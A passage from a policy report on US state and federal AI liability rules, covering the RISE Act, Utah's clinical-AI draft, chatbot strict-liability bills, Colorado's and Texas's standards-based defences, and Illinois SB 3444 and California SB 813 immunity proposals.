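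The patient's best argument might rest on the definition of a learned professional, who must be someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. If the psychiatrist copied the dose without thinking, the patient could argue that the immunity does not apply. The provider would then have to argue that the doctor had thought carefully about a dose that turned out to be dangerous. A court might avoid this question by reading the phrase as a description of the profession in general.

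### The argument for a trained intermediary

Lummis argues for the bill on the grounds that professionals should verify an AI system's output and take responsibility for the advice they give. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) adds that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained people use their tools responsibly. A psychiatrist, for example, has examined the patient, can order another blood test and can ignore the tool. She normally has malpractice insurance too. The developer knows only what someone enters about the patient.

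American courts already apply a similar idea to prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that adequately warns doctors usually does not have to warn patients. But the doctrine mostly concerns warnings, so a patient can still sue over a contaminated batch even if the manufacturer adequately warned her doctor. The RISE Act would go further and protect a developer from claims about the error itself.

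General documentation is also less useful for an AI tool than for a drug. A model card might show that the tool gets one dose in 500 wrong, but not which one. If checking a dose properly takes five minutes, a doctor would spend about 42 hours checking for each error she found. At one error in 5,000, she would spend more than 400 hours. Checking every answer seems less sensible as the tool becomes more accurate, but each remaining error is just as dangerous to the patient.

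*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief on this problem by the American Medical Association, which argues that doctors should not be responsible for preventing clinical AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. Doctors may also soon know less about some tools, because from 28 December a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform.

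Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A doctor who expects jurors to react this way may accept an AI's finding against her own judgement.

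The share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, which supports the RISE Act's requirement for published error rates. In a second experiment, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Doctors could protect themselves by forming their own opinion first, though this would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save. Both experiments are only indirect evidence of over-reliance, because they measured how people judge doctors in invented cases and not how often doctors accept a wrong answer.

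### Utah's newer proposal protects the doctor

On 24 November 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on clinical AI that would reverse the RISE Act's allocation of liability. Nonalgorithmic explains that a court would presume a clinician was careful if she acted on a wrong output and the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

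In the lithium case, a psychiatrist who saw only the dose would probably be protected from liability, and the patient could sue the provider. This gives the provider a reason to show the date of the kidney test, because doctors would then catch more errors and share the liability for those they missed. But if Congress passed the RISE Act, the federal immunity would override the patient's state-law claim against the provider, and the Utah presumption would still protect the doctor. The patient could be left with only a claim against the hospital.

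The draft also defines what counts as a clinician's review of an output. The clinician must assess the individual output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the power to reject it. Checking a sample does not count, and neither does review by someone who has too many outputs or too little time to assess them. A doctor who had to approve 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each.

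Doctronic's Utah trial of an AI that helps renew prescriptions shows how a professional intermediary can be removed in stages. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI may prescribe by itself and reviewers sample about 10% of prescriptions. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the trial, arguing that renewals require a fresh clinical assessment. If the individual checks stopped, a developer would struggle to claim the RISE Act's immunity, because no professional would be using the tool for each patient.

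### Strict liability for chatbots in New Jersey

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would increase the liability of chatbot providers. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. According to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the privacy group EPIC, the bill's supporters describe it as based on a model bill by EPIC and two other advocacy organisations.

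That model, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care". It defines a user as any natural person, so the lithium patient could apparently sue whether she or her psychiatrist asked the question.

The model's wording goes beyond ordinary strict product liability because it does not mention a defect. If a chatbot correctly gives the standard dose of a common painkiller and the user has an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted, the chatbot arguably caused the injury even though its answer was right. The bill separately declares that chatbots are products, and a court might read that declaration to mean that a defect is still required. Legislators could remove the doubt by stating this requirement in the bill.

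Illinois has a similar proposal, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which returned to the House Rules Committee in March. The technology trade group NetChoice (2026) opposes it, arguing that AI systems are not products and that fraud and negligence law already applies to bad actors without punishing responsible developers. But a negligence claim would not help a patient injured by a careful company. Supporters of strict liability would say that the company should pay for such injuries as a cost of selling the product, and can spread that cost across all its customers.

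New York's *Assembly Bill A222A* (New York State Senate, 2025) would impose liability for incorrect or harmful chatbot information that leads to financial loss, which negligence law often leaves uncompensated.

### Product type and customer type as triggers

The type of product indicates everyday dangers better than training compute does. A small company can build a therapy chatbot on someone else's model and put vulnerable people at risk without training anything. But it is hard to decide which products belong in a given category. Many people discuss their mental health with general-purpose chatbots, and it is unclear whether a reasonable person would believe that such a chatbot can help treat a condition. Tobey and colleagues found significant differences in which products the twelve companion-chatbot laws cover, so a provider may have extra duties for a chatbot in Oregon and none for the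 same chatbot in Georgia.

Companies can also try to influence the definitions. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A user threshold is harder to manipulate this way because an exception for one popular product would be obvious.

The type of customer matters because a psychiatrist and a patient can use the same answer differently. But the provider of a general chatbot often does not know who is asking. It could offer a separate service that requires a licence number, though a licence would not prove that a particular question concerned a client. A psychiatrist who asked about her own medication would be asking as a patient, so the RISE Act's immunity would not apply.

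## Recognised standards as a defence: Colorado and Texas

Utah lets a chatbot company write the policy that it must later prove it followed. Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 instead tied their defences to standards written by outside bodies. These standards constrain a company less than they might seem to, because they mostly describe how to manage risk and seldom set a limit on it.

### What the standards ask of a company

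The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four parts:

- Govern: write policies, assign responsibility and train staff.
- Map: work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and keep track of its risks.
- Manage: decide whether to release the system, deal with the worst risks first and respond to failures.

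NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, help with making weapons and users' over-reliance on a system. It suggests more than 200 actions, such as checking the sources a model cites. NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist, and no official body certifies that a company follows it. A court would therefore have little guidance on what "substantial compliance" means.

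ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is stricter in form. A company must have an AI policy, assess how its systems affect people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. An accredited auditor can certify the company, normally for three years with annual checks.

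The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, not whether a particular model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, more than a year before the test incident that led to the European Commission's questions.

### One control, from policy to test log

Suppose the provider in the dieting case has a rule that its model must ask about medication before recommending a fast longer than 24 hours. An assessor could trace that rule through the company's records.

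| Record | Contents | What the assessor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule, a named manager and a limit of 5 failures per 1,000 test conversations | Who approved the limit, and why |
| Risk assessment | Fasting could injure people who take insulin | Whether doctors or past complaints informed it |
| Test log, 3 March | Version 4.1 failed in 14 of 2,000 conversations (0.7%) | The transcripts, and whether the test users wrote like real ones |
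| Release decision, 4 March | The manager postponed the release | Whether she had the power to do so |
| Test log, 20 March | Version 4.2 failed in 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | Whether the company released version 4.2 or something later |
| Complaints file | Reports from users since release | Whether anyone read them and tested again |

These are good records of how a test changed a decision, but they don't show that the model is safe enough. If users have 100,000 conversations a month about long fasts, a failure rate of 0.3% means 300 dangerous answers a month. The second test also doesn't establish that the model meets the company's own limit, because six failures in 2,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.65%.

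Under the NIST framework, a company sets its own limit on how much risk it will tolerate and documents that decision. A competitor with a limit of 50 failures per 1,000 could produce equally good documentation.

### Colorado's presumption and its separate defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, concerned "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care, not generative AI as such. A chatbot that answered questions was exempt from the main duties if its usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The dieting app would have had to do little more than tell users that they were talking to an AI. An employer using the same model to rank job applicants would have had many more duties.

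The Act would have required developers and deployers of these decision-making systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or effect. If the attorney general sued, the court would have presumed, subject to rebuttal, that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the Act's section on developers and any rules the attorney general had made. That section required a developer to give deployers documentation on its system's training data, limits and testing, publish a summary of how it managed the risks, and report known or foreseeable discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

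Read literally, the condition was circular. The section that a developer had to comply with also contained the duty of reasonable care, so the developer would have had to use reasonable care to earn a presumption that it had done so. A court would probably have looked only at the duties to document and report, and the attorney general had the power to settle the question by regulation.

Deployers could earn a similar presumption. They needed a risk management programme that was reasonable given the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as their size and the sensitivity of their data. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need the programme or the yearly impact assessment if it met certain conditions, including not training the system on its own data, but it still had to take reasonable care.

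The Act's affirmative defence was separate from the presumption. It required the company to discover and cure the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review or user feedback it had encouraged, and to otherwise comply with a recognised framework. The text joined the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", so a company that relied on them apparently had to comply with both, although it could use an equally strict alternative instead.

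Suppose the employer's ranking tool marked down applicants over 50. The employer could have used the defence if its own testers had found and fixed the fault, but probably not if a rejected applicant's lawyer had found it first. The Act did not specify whether a cure meant only correcting the software or also reconsidering applicants already rejected.

This defence partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern about investigating dangers, because finding the fault was the first step towards protection. But both the defence and the presumption applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected applicant could still have sued under existing discrimination law, perhaps using the employer's test results as evidence.

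### Why Colorado replaced the Act

No company ever used either protection, because the Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but published his reservations about its effect on innovation and competition. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), five other leading Colorado Democrats successfully pressed the legislature in 2025 to delay it. One of them was Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026 after attempts to amend the Act's substance failed.

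xAI sued to block the Act on 9 April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case and argued that the Act violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and religion (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarises the complaint). On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case.

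Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. A bipartisan committee of legislators had recommended the new approach, and the bill had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

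### What documents do under the new Colorado law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) points out, the bill removes the duty of care. Without that duty, a presumption of reasonable care would have had no purpose, and the legislature dropped it, along with the discover-and-cure defence and every mention of NIST and ISO.

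Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and keep records for three years. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, let a human reconsider them. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Complying with the new law is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

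A developer's documents can nevertheless limit its liability in a discrimination suit. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If a provider's documents rule out use in hiring and an employer ranks applicants with the model anyway, the employer alone would normally be liable. But if the provider had advertised the model to recruiters, the advertising would be enough to make it liable despite the documents.

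The law also leaves out general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. It does not require the provider to enforce the policy. A provider that does not want to sell to employers or lenders could therefore get more protection from one sentence in its terms of use than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

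Some details were still unsettled late in the year. The Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules in August and must adopt the required ones before January (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses had received only a cover letter's promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted at least a year after the final rules, or a binding version of the promise. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date in *A view from DC*. The draft rules also cover a separate Colorado chatbot law, which requires operators to estimate users' ages and have a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

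### Texas: a defence to violations that require intent

Texas legislators also began with a broad bill on "high-risk" systems, HB 1709 of December 2024, and then narrowed it, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes. The law they passed, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026.

Most of the rules for private companies in the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on a protected group is not enough alone to prove that intent. Some bans apply only if a company's "sole intent" was forbidden, such as producing sexual deepfakes. Dangerous fasting advice that nobody intended would not violate the law.

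Only the attorney general can sue, apart from some sanctions that licensing agencies may add. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured but didn't, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not cure. A court may not hold a company liable because somebody else misused its system. Nor may it do so if the company discovered the violation through:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believed there was a violation
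- testing, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour
- following a state agency's guidelines
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

The statute makes compliance with the NIST framework a condition for using the internal-review route, because the clause about NIST ends with the words "an internal review process". A company that followed the NIST profile perfectly would have no defence under this clause if the attorney general discovered the violation first, while a company that found it by testing would not need to follow any framework. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* and Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* both describe compliance as a defence in its own right, but the statute does not support that reading.

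The defence adds little protection when a violation requires intent. If an employer's tool marks down women by accident, the employer has not violated HB 149 and needs no defence. An employer that deliberately built the tool to reject women would already know this, so it could hardly claim to have discovered it through testing. The defence could help if one manager had secretly instructed the tool to reject women and the company's testers found the instruction, since a court might otherwise treat the manager's intent as the company's.

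The case is harder if the company finds accidental bias in March and keeps selling the tool until September. The attorney general could argue that by then the company intended the result, and cite the March test log as proof that it knew. But the log would also be evidence that the company discovered the problem through testing. Unlike Colorado's 2024 defence, the Texas clause does not require a cure, so read literally it might protect the company. A court could avoid that outcome by treating the decision to continue selling as a separate violation, which the test had not discovered.

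The defence is more useful for the few duties that don't depend on intent. Health-care providers, for example, must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A clinic that reviewed its forms and found the notice missing could rely on the defence if it followed the NIST profile.

HB 149 also contains a rebuttable presumption that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". Every company in Texas has this presumption, whereas companies in Colorado would have had to qualify for theirs. But nothing else in the Texas chapter requires reasonable care, so the presumption is probably left over from HB 1709, which did contain such a duty.

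Good records are likely to help a company most before any lawsuit. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, known limitations, performance measures and monitoring. He must then give the company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if it cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent another. Because of this notice period, the earliest possible lawsuit was in March 2026, and disputes that end in a cure may never appear in court records.

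### Controls that grow with the number of employees

Texas also passed SB 2610 in 2025, a law on data breaches rather than AI, which combines tiers with a safe harbour. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 542. Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees that hold sensitive personal information. After a breach, victims cannot recover exemplary (punitive) damages from a business that can show it had a suitable security programme at the time.

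| Employees | Controls the business needs for protection |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified requirements, including password policies and staff training |
| 20 to 99 | Moderate requirements, including the first group of the Center for Internet Security's controls |
| 100 to 249 | A full recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards, plus any federal data-security laws and payment-card standard that apply |
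| 250 or more | No protection available |

A business has at least a year to adapt when one of the recognised standards changes. Colorado's 2024 Act and HB 149 give less certainty, because they refer to the latest version of NIST's AI documents without any such period. A revision of the NIST framework could therefore change what a company must do to earn a state's protection. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion.

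The bands in SB 2610 match the controls to what a business can afford, but the number of employees is a poor measure of the harm a business could cause. A dieting app with 15 employees might hold the medical details of two million people and would need only the simplified requirements, while a builder with 150 employees might hold only its own payroll and would need a full framework. The number or sensitivity of the records would be a better measure of risk, and a business could estimate both.

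A separate clause requires every security programme to conform to a recognised framework, with no exception for the smallest firms. Read literally, it would require a ten-person business to meet the full framework as well as the simplified requirements, which would make the bands pointless. A court would probably prefer a reading that gives the bands some effect, but a small business cannot be sure of that in advance.

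The protection is limited. Suppose thieves use stolen bank details to take $400,000 from a company's customers, who have no other losses. Texas generally caps exemplary damages at twice the economic loss plus a limited amount for other harm, so the company could face up to $800,000 on top of the $400,000. The safe harbour removes only the $800,000. But a Texas jury can award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a company that really maintained a good security programme would rarely be guilty of any of these. The company mainly benefits by being able to remove the threat of such damages from settlement talks more quickly. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* argues that the law does little to change the risks for businesses, and calls it a step back from other states' reforms.

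### Ohio's broader defence

Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* names Ohio and Utah among the models for SB 2610. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses much more protection than SB 2610 does. A business of any size has an affirmative defence to tort claims that its poor security caused a data breach if it follows a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. If it proves the defence, the victims recover nothing on those claims, though they may still sue for breach of contract.

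In Ohio, the programme must suit five factors rather than a size band: the business's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of its information, the cost of security tools and its resources. The 15-person dieting company would need stronger controls there than in Texas because it holds medical details, but it could not know whether its programme was adequate until a court had weighed all five factors. The Texas bands are cruder but, apart from the drafting problem, easier to apply.

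Both laws rest on standards that an assessor can check more easily than the NIST AI framework. The first group of the Center for Internet Security's controls contains 56 basic measures, such as keeping a list of the company's devices and requiring a second form of identification for remote access. An assessor can check whether the list of devices exists. There is no comparable set of measures for making a chatbot's medical advice safe, so an AI law that copied Ohio's defence would protect companies for following a much less definite standard.

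Even for cybersecurity, it would be hard to detect whether a safe harbour prevents breaches. Suppose 5% of firms have a breach each year, and a new law persuades one firm in ten to adopt controls that halve its risk. The overall rate would fall only to 4.75%. A researcher would need roughly 120,000 firms in a state with the law, and as many in a state without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Better security might also hide the effect, because firms that monitor their systems discover breaches that others miss. Surveys of which controls firms adopted, and court records of how often they raised the defence, would probably give a clearer answer with far fewer firms.

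## Shields against catastrophic-harm suits: Illinois SB 3444 and California SB 813

The AI defences in Colorado and Texas concern suits by the attorney general. Two other state bills, like the federal RISE Act, dealt with suits by injured people. Illinois SB 3444, which has not passed, would make developers immune from liability for some of the worst disasters their models could cause, mainly in return for documents that the developers write themselves. California's SB 813 originally offered protection to companies whose models a private body had certified, but legislators removed almost all of that protection before the bill became law in September 2026.

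### Which disasters SB 3444 covers

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on 4 February 2026. The bill protects any developer that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. The bill sets no revenue threshold, so a start-up with one very large model could claim the immunity.

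The immunity applies only to "critical harms". A frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also have come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring at least negligence if a person did it.

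Quartz (2026) lists developing such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill a weapon counts only if the harm reaches one of the two thresholds.

California's SB 53 also sets a minimum size for catastrophes, which limits a company's duties to the gravest dangers. In a law that grants immunity, a minimum size has the strange effect of protecting the developer only when the harm is large enough. If a model's cyberattack seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue the developer for negligence, but if it injured 100, none of them could, provided the developer met the bill's conditions. The developer's lawyers would have a reason to argue that the disaster was worse than the plaintiffs said.

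A cap on total damages would keep a company in business, as the bill would, but victims would still receive something. The cap would therefore address a concern that a defender of the bill could raise, which is that only claims on this scale threaten to destroy a company, since it can insure against smaller ones.

Unlike SB 53, SB 3444 also doesn't require the 100 injuries to come from a single incident. Encouraging someone to commit suicide can be a crime in Illinois. If 100 users killed themselves over several years after a chatbot encouraged them to, its developer might argue that the deaths together were one critical harm and that no family could sue. A court might well reject that argument, perhaps because the users took part in the conversations, but the bill's wording doesn't rule it out.

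### What a developer must do to be immune

Section 10(a) sets the conditions.

| Condition | What the developer must do | What the bill does not require |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Reasonable care |
| Safety protocol | Publish a "high-level summary" of its tests, risk thresholds, safeguards, security and monitoring | A minimum level of safety, or approval by anyone else |
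| Adherence | Follow the protocol before releasing the model | Following it afterwards |
| Transparency report | Summarise the test results, and the steps taken against any risks, at release | Full results, or proof that the steps worked |

The developer must explain in its protocol "whether and how" it will use outsiders to assess risks, so it can comply by writing that it won't use any. It must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but need only give an "illustrative summary" of what it may do when a model reaches one. It may also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information, and nobody checks whether the redactions are justified.

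Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to run 50 tests of whether its model will help users make a nerve agent. The model gives useful help in 10 of them. The developer adds a filter, reports that it "found and addressed some risks", and releases the model without testing the filter. It has still followed its protocol, which required only the first 50 tests. If a user then got past the filter and killed 200 people, the victims' families could win only by showing that the release was reckless.

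Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so the case would depend on what the developer knew. The 10 failures would help the families show that knowledge. A developer that had promised only vague "safety testing" and had never asked about nerve agents would have left much less evidence of what it knew. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers applies strongly to this bill because developers choose which tests to promise.

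The rule on adherence leaves the largest gap. A developer that runs its own model must describe how it will monitor the model for critical harm and respond to it, but it could cancel the monitoring the day after release and keep its immunity, unless cancelling was reckless. Yet some failures appear only in use, especially in agents that work for hours in systems their developer has never seen.

The bill does not specify who must prove these conditions. A defendant normally has to prove an exemption it relies on, but a developer could argue that the plaintiff must prove recklessness. The burden of proof would matter a great deal because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

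### Other ways to qualify

A developer need not publish a protocol or report for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, from one it has already evaluated. This would spare developers paperwork for minor updates. But a developer may fail to foresee a difference because it hasn't tested the new model, and a court would have to decide whether that failure was reasonable.

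Section 10(b) gives a developer that has produced a similar protocol two more routes. It can agree to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's Code of Practice, or it can sign an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about those already released.

The Code is much more demanding than SB 3444, and most leading developers have already signed its safety chapter. However, the bill requires a developer only to agree to the Code, not to have kept its commitments. Likewise, a developer can rely on a federal agreement even if its model has not passed any test and the agency has not run one. The developer must certify to the Illinois attorney general that it has a suitable agreement. A false certificate would violate the Act, but the Act sets no penalty.

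A developer that takes either route "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)". That subsection sets out the document requirements, but it also requires that the developer did not cause the harm recklessly. Read literally, the bill would treat a reckless developer that had signed a European code as if it had not been reckless.

A court would probably look for a narrower reading. It could reason that a company "complies" with a duty to publish something, whereas recklessness is a fact about how the company behaved, which no agreement can change. This argument is weakened by the exception for similar models just before section 10(b), which refers to "the requirements of paragraphs (1) and (2)", meaning the two documents. The drafters could have used the same phrase in section 10(b) if they had meant only the documents, and legislators could still add it to remove the doubt.

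Section 25 is also generous to developers because it treats them as complying with the Act if they comply with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 may well qualify, so a large developer could gain immunity in Illinois by doing what California already requires. The same section would end the Act if Congress passed overlapping requirements for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would probably have that effect, although it has no provision shielding developers from lawsuits.

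### OpenAI's support and the bill's failure

OpenAI announced its support for SB 3444 in April 2026. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that this seemed to be a change of strategy, because OpenAI had previously focused on opposing bills that could make AI companies liable. Several policy experts told Wired that SB 3444 was more extreme than the bills OpenAI had supported. In a press statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI praised the approach for focusing on serious harm from the most advanced systems. That is a good reason to require safety protocols, but it does not explain why publishing one should end a victim's claim.

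Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because its approach to corporate liability was weak and Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. A rival bill, SB 3261, set its threshold for a catastrophe at 50 people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

SB 3444 reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media in February, according to PPC Land. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. By 27 May the legislature had passed SB 315, which requires annual audits and gives developers no immunity. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, so OpenAI's support for stricter rules did not depend on getting immunity. Unless legislators revive SB 3444, it will expire in January.

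### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 relied on outside experts, while SB 3444 relied on the developer. SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, and in March Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, sponsored the bill. Dean Ball, who wrote the draft federal statute with the threshold of 25 million users, helped develop the certification idea.

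Under the March version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time. A company could volunteer to have one check its precautions and certify its model. The bill first called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and later "independent verification organizations". The table shows how the reward for using one shrank.

| Version | Role of the private body | Effect in an injury suit |
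|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Certifies models and applications | Complete defence for anyone sued, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Certifies, under state rules on conflicts of interest | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless there is contrary evidence |
| 5 January 2026 | Certifies, under a new state commission | No special effect |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Assesses risks but does not certify | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

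*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, said that the bill's first version gave "near total immunity". In the analysis's main example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but keeps its cars on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The bill would have protected deployers even if they had done nothing to earn the certificate. It would also have given them a reason not to investigate a certified product, because knowledge of a danger could be used to argue that they had caused harm on purpose.

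At the hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that only developers could use. A plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". Expert testimony that a sensible company would have tested more might have been enough, so the presumption would have changed little in a negligence case. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none.

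SB 813 spent the next eight months in the Senate Appropriations Committee, where cost was one obstacle. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of "unknown, potentially significant" costs for the state's Department of Justice, which would have had to vet the certifiers. The bill also had opponents inside and outside industry. Children's advocates and lawyers for injured consumers objected to any shield. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and both it and the trade group TechNet objected that the certifying bodies would exclude industry.

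Late in 2025 Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios that a refined bill would return the next year with a different type of legal protection, but the January 2026 version contained no legal protection. TechNet now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on 27 January, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

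In the Assembly, the bill briefly included a seven-member commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and another for companies that went well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final version has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. Legislators passed it on 30 August (ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*).

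### The law California ended up with

The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers. No company has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that companies need in order to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

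These laws prepare for audits that California does not yet require. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier AI bills that lost their audit requirements before passage. It suggests that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who could do the audits and by what standards. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) links the signing to recent incidents Governor Newsom mentioned in his statement. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

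In a lawsuit, the new law adds little to the ordinary rule that compliance with a standard is evidence of care but does not settle the case. A plaintiff would struggle to exclude an audit as irrelevant, but she could use it to show what the auditor had criticised. Oddly, the clause makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed", not the result. The auditor must also have followed "a standard identified under this chapter", but the agency no longer has to write standards for models, so it is unclear which standards will count.

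Fathom has promoted the idea in other states, with modest results so far. In April 2026, Virginia's governor signed a law that requires a legislative commission to study independent verification (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom's announcement. Ohio's HB 628 would go further by licensing verifiers (Maisva, 2026).

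### Should a private certificate protect a company?

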